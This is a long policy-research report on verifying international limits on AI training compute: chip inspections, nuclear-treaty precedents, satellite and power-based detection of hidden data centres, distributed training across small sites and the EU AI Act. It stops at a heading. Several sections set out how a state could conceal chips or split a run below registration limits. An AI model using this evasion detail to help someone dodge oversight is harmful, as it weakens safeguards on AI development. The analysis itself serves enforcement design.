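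Whoever issues the licences could cripple another country's AI industry during a trade dispute, not only after a violation. One remedy is to require approval from several governments. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the host's own chips issue the licences while inspectors monitor them, so the inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

Shutting a site down requires none of this technology. Inspectors can seal the power supply, read the meter and leave cameras running. Harack and colleagues do not pursue this option because it would badly damage a country's AI industry. At $2 per chip-hour, closing a site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year in lost rent. A government that saw further AI development as an urgent danger might accept that cost, since a shutdown works even if inspectors cannot tell one computation from another.

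### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Mechanisms that "need R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the ratings for the main tools in this section.

| Tool | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
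|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Needs many inspectors and leaves gaps between visits |
| Power metering | Deployable for rough detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Recognising training from power and traffic | Deployable with a cooperative operator | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | New training methods need less communication |
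| Re-running samples of training | Needs R&D | No proof that forgeries will fail |
| Confidential computing for inspections | Needs R&D | Does not yet cover work spread over many chips |
| Operation counters inside chips | Needs R&D | No prototype secure enough for inspections |
| Licences and off-switches inside chips | Needs R&D | Owners can attack the chip physically |
| Approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

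Inspectors could therefore count chips and monitor power now, but they could not yet check what a determined government was computing. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods to need years of research, though they think one type of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years.

The cost depends heavily on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors should be much cheaper, but it would still be a large job. The 5.9 million chips expected from Nvidia in 2026 would need one sensor each, or about 740,000 sensors in total if every eight chips shared one. Baker and colleagues list two grant programmes for such hardware, from 2024 and 2025, which total $14 million at most.

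### What nuclear inspections can teach

The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors measure it and install seals and cameras. The agency spends roughly €150 million a year on verification, about the price of 5,000 H100s, and covers more than a thousand facilities.

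The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how quickly a country could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. By the same logic, a site with 10,000 H100s would need constant monitoring under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because it could reach that limit in 28 hours. It would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so under that limit a visit every few months might be enough.

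New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The trusted cluster similarly lets inspectors check whether the host obeyed the rule while revealing little else. Baker and colleagues also borrow the practice of escorting inspectors and having them read their instruments on site, so that no device has to send data out of the building.

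Nuclear material is easier to monitor than computing in several ways. Ansari points out that it is radioactive, so border detectors can find it, whereas chips give off no such signal. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks exactly like one that has not. Inspectors who find missing plutonium may be able to recover it, but a finished model can be copied before they arrive.

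The nuclear system also took decades to build and depends on the consent of the countries it inspects. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Espionage and untrusted chips

Governments will suspect that a rival's sensors are meant for spying or sabotage. Both papers propose that the two sides agree on simple devices, examine the designs together and take apart a random sample. Harack and colleagues also advise countries to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspections expose less. These precautions are fairly convincing for a power meter but less so for the neutral data centre, which would hold several countries' most valuable models and attract every capable intelligence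 service.

The inspected country may also have designed or made the chips. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could dissect a sample, but that would be slow and expensive. Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies for confidential computing and related functions.

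For this reason, Baker and colleagues would rely more on separate devices that the inspectors can trust. They would check the speed of the host's chips by comparing them with known ones, and try to have the host convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware. This avoids relying on the security features of the host's chips, but it makes the measurements less precise. The lost precision matters little if the threshold is high, but it matters a great deal if the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, which two thousand H100s at half speed could reach in under two weeks. The RAND design is meant for a larger scale than this.

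Scher and Thiergart respond to doubts about immature hardware by arguing that inspectors can often make up for it with more access, such as reading code, interviewing engineers or staying on site permanently. But each of these reveals more secrets, so a government that wanted an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusion than one that could wait for better tools.

### Sites that nobody declares

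Inspecting declared data centres does not reveal undeclared ones. The inspectors' chip counts can help only indirectly, by showing how many of the chips that factories have made are unaccounted for. If inspectors could not find 1% of the roughly 40 million H100e expected worldwide by the end of 2026, 400,000 H100e would be missing. Some might be broken or in storage, and the count would not show where the rest were.

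## Finding hidden data centres: how small a secret site can be

How hard it is to find missing chips depends on the compute threshold. If the threshold is high, searchers can look for buildings with the power supply of a small town, but if it is low, they may have to find a few racks in a basement.

Koopmanschap and Barten identified the search for hidden data centres as the first part of enforcement to fail, and compared the search methods in eight proposals. Six include satellites, five include aircraft or drones, five include checks on electricity use, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Most of the proposals don't address how small a site each method could find, so Koopmanschap and Barten examined four sizes: 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e.

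### What shows from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment reveals the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with about 10 megawatts (MW). Removing that much heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with many towers stands out.

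A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested the idea in 2025 with a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis, as they acknowledge. Four misses is a very small number, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW. A program with a good hit rate can also still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

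Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and see a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them. For a site that nobody is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten rate the methods as follows.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
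| Power records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

If the owner tries to hide the site, all three methods are expected to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000.

### What electricity use reveals

A data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could look for data centres by searching its records for large, steady loads, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, paper mills and chemical plants also have them. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

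The number of candidates rises steeply as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Thirty teams that each inspected one site a day could visit 1,325 sites in about six weeks, but 30,000 would take them nearly three years. These counts exclude other buildings that use similar amounts of electricity. The United States has millions of commercial electricity customers comparable in size to a 0.1 MW data centre, which could power about 100 H100e.

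Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every site with unusually high power use, including all aluminium smelters, in case someone had turned one into a data centre. They point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines such sites need. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could detect the work.

A government could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Obtaining power records also requires the cooperation of electricity companies, which a state running a secret project could order to refuse.

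### Tracing owners and asking people

Epoch AI finds large data centres without any special access. Its *Methodology* describes searching news reports and databases, then checking the results against satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has documented hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently counted in H100e). That share is low, but Epoch AI looks only for the largest sites. It told 404 Media nothing about secret projects. Its published explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, is that some sites are too obscure to find and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

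A chip's owner is easier to trace than its location. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the five largest American owners hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

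The bound is not very reliable, because a sales record may list the wrong owner. In the Supermicro case, the records allegedly listed a Southeast Asian company while the servers were in China. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so some of them are presumably listed under the companies that first bought them. It estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, so the error could be large.

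A hidden site needs more than chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks report unusual hardware purchases and that customs officers look for regions that import more chips than their declared sites need. A buyer could respond by using shell companies or older chips.

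Informants may be the best hope of finding data centres too small for cameras and meters to detect. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But as at declared sites, a small and loyal team is less likely to include an informant.

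### How much a hidden site could train

An H100 might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice, about 40% of its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would do 4 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table gives the times for all four sizes.

| Size of site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
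| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 H100e | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Under the strictest limit, a site that satellites cannot recognise could finish a forbidden run in a month. Under the loosest limit, a project would need close to 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish one within a year, unless it could link several smaller sites.

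Newer chips make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart's figure implies that 10 MW can power only about 7,700 H100s, but they also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, 10 MW would run about 20,000 H100e of chips two years newer than the H100, such as Nvidia's first Blackwells, and about 50,000 H100e of chips four years newer. A site with 10,000 H100e would need only 5 MW with chips two years newer and 2 MW with chips four years newer, and 2 MW is less than the power of one of the sites that Clymer's program missed.

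Clymer's result is therefore better read as a limit on power (10 MW) than on computing capacity (10,000 H100e). In a year, a 10 MW site could perform about 10^26 FLOP with H100s, or about 6 × 10^26 with chips four years newer. Satellites alone could not enforce a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. They could still help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but the margin is now small.

### Falling compute needs

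Better software narrows the margin further. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 3,300 next year, 1,100 the year after and 370 after three years. By then, the project would need only a site that could pass for a supermarket, instead of one that satellites can usually find.

Algorithmic efficiency is usually assumed to triple each year, but recent estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about a threefold gain, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with openly released models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

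Estimates that include better data and later stages of training are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing that any model from 2023 to 2025 used to reach each level of capability. This requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The paper's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

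The table applies each central estimate to a run that needs 10,000 chips today.

| Source | Yearly gain | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 6,250 | 3,900 | 2,400 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 500 | 25 | 1 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as forecasts for a secret project. The high estimates describe how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached, and part of the gain comes from training on the output of stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. A hidden project could copy existing models this way, but it would have no stronger model to learn from if it tried to surpass them.

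Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, small secret runs benefit less than large ones, and a cap on large runs would slow the measured rate of progress. MIRI's proposed ban on some research would slow it further. Even so, a threefold gain is enough to defeat satellite searches within a few years, and the newer estimates don't suggest that regulators can safely plan for less.

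### MIRI's timetable for the search

To find existing chips, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare every cluster above 16 H100e, a size that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would register the largest clusters first, with deadlines that closely track how long a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Clusters above | Deadline for registration | Time to 10^24 FLOP, by MIRI's estimate |
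|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

MIRI assumes each chip runs at about its full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the runs would take two and a half times as long, so officials would have some room for delay.

On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop owners from removing chips. They would then work through several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers, and interview the people who build and maintain data centres. Governments could offer to buy chips from small owners, including broken ones that someone might repair. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading undeclared chips. A software update could make chips report their location, though owners could refuse to install it.

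Foreign inspectors would have to check that a government had not left out its own secret sites. Scher and colleagues rate sales records, inspections and whistleblowers as very useful for this check down to 100 H100e, well below the size at which they expect satellites and power monitoring to help. These ratings are judgements and don't come from tests. Inspectors also need a suspected site to visit, so detecting small sites depends heavily on honest records and on people willing to talk.

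The first deadlines look achievable for declared sites, because a few large data centres hold most of the world's chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a different proposal called Plan A, say about 99% of chips are in large sites that owners could declare. The other 1% would be enough for 400 clusters of 1,000 H100e each.

### Governments that try to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten say that an owner might be able to conceal a site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that their analysis of concealment is incomplete and very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

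A government could put the chips in a mine, an existing factory, or a power plant, where a large electricity supply looks normal. Pumping the heat into a lake or the sea would remove the need for cooling towers. Vibration sensors might detect the machinery underground, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepting internet traffic would not help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

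A secret site seems less likely to be underwater than on land. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could in principle train on 100,000 H100e under the sea, but that hiding them on land would be much easier. Large training runs need constant repairs by hand, and ships would probably reveal the site during construction or maintenance.

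In the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) from a verified deal with the United States without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The median estimate, before any later detection, is 1.5 million H100e, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million. The stock is expected to be 40 million at the end of 2026, so the median must refer to a later year. With the 2026 stock, the same percentages would give 40,000 to 560,000 H100e. The smaller amount would take about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the larger amount less than two months.

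Plan A can tolerate a leak of this size because it lets monitored projects continue. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with these. Under a complete halt, the secret project could overtake them.

### What secret nuclear sites suggest

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades, with mixed results. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear sites while under IAEA inspection, and that the inspections failed to reveal them. The agency's original agreements concentrated on declared sites. The agency did not conclude that a building in Syria had very likely been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

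Governments strengthened the inspection system in the 1990s because Iraq had come close to building a nuclear bomb. Under the newer agreements, called Additional Protocols, inspectors can ask to visit almost any location in a country. They have since found traces of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites in Iran, at least some of them after tips from other governments. But Baker knows of no country that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under such an agreement, so inspectors' ability to find one under these rules is nearly untested. For 2021, the agency had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both types of agreement.

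The IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, so an AI inspectorate probably would too. It would also need the right to visit suspect buildings, because an accusation based only on secret intelligence may not convince other governments.

The record is better when judged by whether any country acquired a nuclear weapon. Baker counts seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and barred by it from having them. None acquired one while still a member, though North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal. Nuclear programmes take many years, so investigators could miss a site for a long time and still find it before it produced a weapon.

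Whether an AI agreement would have that much time depends on its threshold. Iran began building its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain in about 2006, and Western governments exposed it in 2009. If a site with 10,000 H100e stayed hidden for three years, it could complete more than 370 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, but less than half of one run of 10^27.

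## Training one model across many sites

Distributed training would let a developer combine several sites that are each too small for a forbidden training run. Until a few years ago, ordinary networks were far too slow for this. Newer methods need much less communication, which weakens any rule that is applied to one building at a time.

### Why the chips normally sit together

During training, each chip processes a different part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then average their results so that they all begin the next step with the same weights. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Frontier models are also too large for a single chip, so developers divide each model among many chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

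*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that these connections carry hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A good home internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home connections in the usual way. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years.

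The chips also have to wait for each other, so one fault can stop them all. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. A company can repair and restart its own cluster, but a training run spread across strangers' computers would be stopped almost all the time.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. This cuts traffic between sites up to 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality in the team's tests.

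Sites can also compress what they send, for instance by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, compressed the updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. Together, these savings would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year.

The main drawback is wasted computing. Copies that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless several sites share one copy, which requires more communication.

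Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train its model INTELLECT-2.

### The largest public runs

The table shows three runs over the internet. The total for Pluralis-8B is calculated from its size and training data.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Participating sites or machines | Reported loss |
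|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time | Chips idle 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in total | Chips idle 5.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 over 40 days | 37% less efficient than a central H100 cluster |

Covenant-72B was the largest known run of this kind as of May 2026. It used about half the computing that the strictest proposed limit allows, and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Newer frontier models have probably used more.

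The losses in the table measure different things, and idle time does not include the loss of quality when copies of the model diverge. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in data centres on almost twice as much text. The Covenant model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on some other tests. The training data differ too, so this is only rough evidence that 20 sites can train a model without a large loss of quality.

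Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It still doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. But a compute threshold is fixed, so an internet run could exceed it while remaining far behind the frontier. If 20-fold annual growth continued, a successor to Covenant would pass even the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in late 2028.

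There may be too few willing participants for that. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This would exceed the two stricter limits but is only 2% of the loosest. Its volunteers were helping medical research, and presumably fewer people would join an illegal project.

### A company linking its own campuses

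*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a company that coordinates its own sites and a community that trains a model without central control. The two use similar methods but create different problems for a regulator.

Large companies link sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

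Every site in Epoch AI's plan would draw at least 300 megawatts, so none could be secret. A regulator would only need to add up the computing at all the company's sites. That becomes harder if some are abroad. DeepMind's latest method makes distant sites more practical because it does not need specially built links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

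The same method can keep a run going when some of its sites fail. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips with frequent faults. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster. Closing one site would therefore slow a run without stopping it. That would matter if the sites were in several countries and only one government wanted to act, but it hardly matters if the company obeys an order to stop.

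### Volunteers on the open internet

Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and no participant held the whole model. Kryś and colleagues worry that a network like this could one day be impossible to shut down, because there would be no company that could be ordered to stop it and no building to close.

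Today's projects still have weak points. Pluralis used a single service to control which machines could join its training run, and Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company. A government could have disrupted either run with an order to one firm. These projects also recruit in public, so nobody has to search for them.

Each of Covenant's participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are equivalent to about 18 H100s. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires registration at 16 H100 equivalents, so every participant would have had to register.

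### An evader linking small hidden sites

The hardest case for the rules is a developer who keeps every site just below the registration limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this case with sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, home-speed internet connections and a training run of about two years. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that proposed the rules.

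| Threshold (FLOP) | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Computing left after losses from distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 37% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% |

The run in the first row depends little on distributed training, since one of these sites could do about four-fifths of it alone. In the last row, the model would also be too small for the amount of training it received. Rahman estimates that it would be only as good as one trained in the ordinary way with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

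The results for large networks are uncertain. Rahman bases the loss estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, extrapolates to up to 250 times as many, and assumes that the evader has enough good data and that no site falls behind. But Covenant's developers compressed their updates far more than Rahman had originally assumed possible. Covenant makes the 34-site result seem plausible, but nobody has come close to testing thousands of sites.

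A slowdown in AI progress would give evaders more time to train a model. Rahman calculates that at the current rate of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. If progress slowed sharply, a two-year run could be worthwhile. Finishing in six months instead of two years would take at least four times as many sites, but informants and inspectors would have less time to find them.

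Rahman does not model a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but at the same efficiency it would take about 47,000 of these tiny sites, and it is hard to imagine anyone keeping that many secret. A state could instead use about 160 sites of 1,000 H100e each, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year even if linking them wasted half the computing. Satellites probably could not recognise any of these sites. Together they would need 160,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

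### What happens to each kind of rule

Training one model across many sites weakens per-site limits the most, because a developer can get around them by using more and smaller sites, which are also harder to find.

Per-customer limits also weaken, because a developer can use several cloud accounts at once instead of one after another. Kryś and colleagues think the data passing between the accounts might reveal the training run if providers shared their records.

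A limit on the total number of chips that one owner may hold is much harder to evade by splitting up a cluster, because the wasted computing increases the number of chips a run needs. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much when the developer spreads it out. A registry that counts each chip from the factory onwards would record the same total whether the chips were in one building or 34. It would still have to identify owners who conceal their holdings by using several companies.

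A registry would struggle to account for chips that already exist. Rahman's 34 sites would contain 544 chips, or about 0.001% of the roughly 40 million H100e expected worldwide by the end of 2026. No registry started now could be complete enough to rule out a gap that small. The 10^26 run would need about 75,000 chips, still only 0.2% of the total, but buying that many would leave more evidence.

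Developers can also mix old and new chips in one run, so unregistered chips could supplement registered ones. Consumer graphics chips are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, but the Pluralis run shows that they can do useful training, so far only on a small scale. Registering them would bring millions of gamers into a system meant for data centres.

### Countermeasures and their costs

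Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are his judgements, and the last column covers people who are not breaking any rule.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
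| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slower connections would make evasion more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But small sites can use ordinary internet services, so a government would have to slow everyone's connections. Monitoring the traffic would achieve little, because most of it is encrypted and a site might need less bandwidth than the average American household has.

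Limits on the links between groups of chips are more practical inside declared data centres, where inspectors can check the cables. But Scher and Thiergart, who favour such limits, acknowledge that methods like DiLoCo weaken them. Their limit slows a forbidden training run by making the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting for data, so a method that needs much less communication speeds up the run almost in proportion. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit, and at some point the limit would slow permitted work too.

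Halving the registration limit to 8 H100e would also force an evader to use at least twice as many sites, but anyone with a standard server of eight H100s would then be at the limit. Even the proposed limit of 16 H100e would affect many small users. A server with eight B200s is just above it, so a university that bought one would have to register it.

Rahman would instead add a limit on memory, because some chips can hold a large model despite being fairly slow. Any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of AI chip memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would have to register. A server with eight H100s would remain exempt. He estimates that under this rule an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. The extra cost would not stop a rich company, but the extra sites would need more staff and suppliers,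 any of whom might reveal the evasion.

For that reason, whistleblower rewards should work better against a scattered project than against a single secret building. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report violations of the chip export controls. Rahman suggests a similar programme for illegal training runs. One tip could lead inspectors to a site whose records reveal others, but inspectors would need to search the suspected sites at the same time, because the rest of the network could keep training without the first.

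## Licensing developers: the EU AI Act and the proposed US ban on superintelligence

A training run may use dozens of sites or cloud accounts, but it usually has one developer. The leading developers have known addresses, bank accounts and hundreds of engineers who know what they are building. A government can question the engineers, demand documents, fine the company or prosecute its managers without finding the chips.

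Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's would license developers or users. Four would require an authority to approve training runs in advance. Some national and regional lawmakers have focused on developers instead. The European Union has imposed duties on the developers of the largest models since August 2025, and a bill in the US Congress would ban some AI systems.

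### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it for officials to deal with.

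The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, ask for source code, and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' sales. For a developer with annual sales below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, not much more than the roughly $11 million it would cost to rent the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Losing the European market would usually cost a developer more than the fine.

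The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it did not propose changing this timetable. Fines may still take a long time. The first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came two years after the Commission opened the case. At that pace, an AI case opened on the first possible day would end in August 2028.

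The Commission also depends on developers to report honestly how much computing power they use. Ansari found that the EU has no independent technical way to check the figures, though officials could compare them with cloud bills and chip purchases.

The Act would need a major change before it could enforce a slowdown, because it governs placing models on the market, and Article 2 excludes research and development before release. The AI Office may hear about a large training run before it ends, but it cannot forbid the run, and the developer doesn't need its approval to release the model either. Lawmakers could create a licence by requiring developers to get the AI Office's approval before they start training. The paperwork would be much the same, but the AI Office would need enough experts to judge each application.

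### What the American bill would forbid

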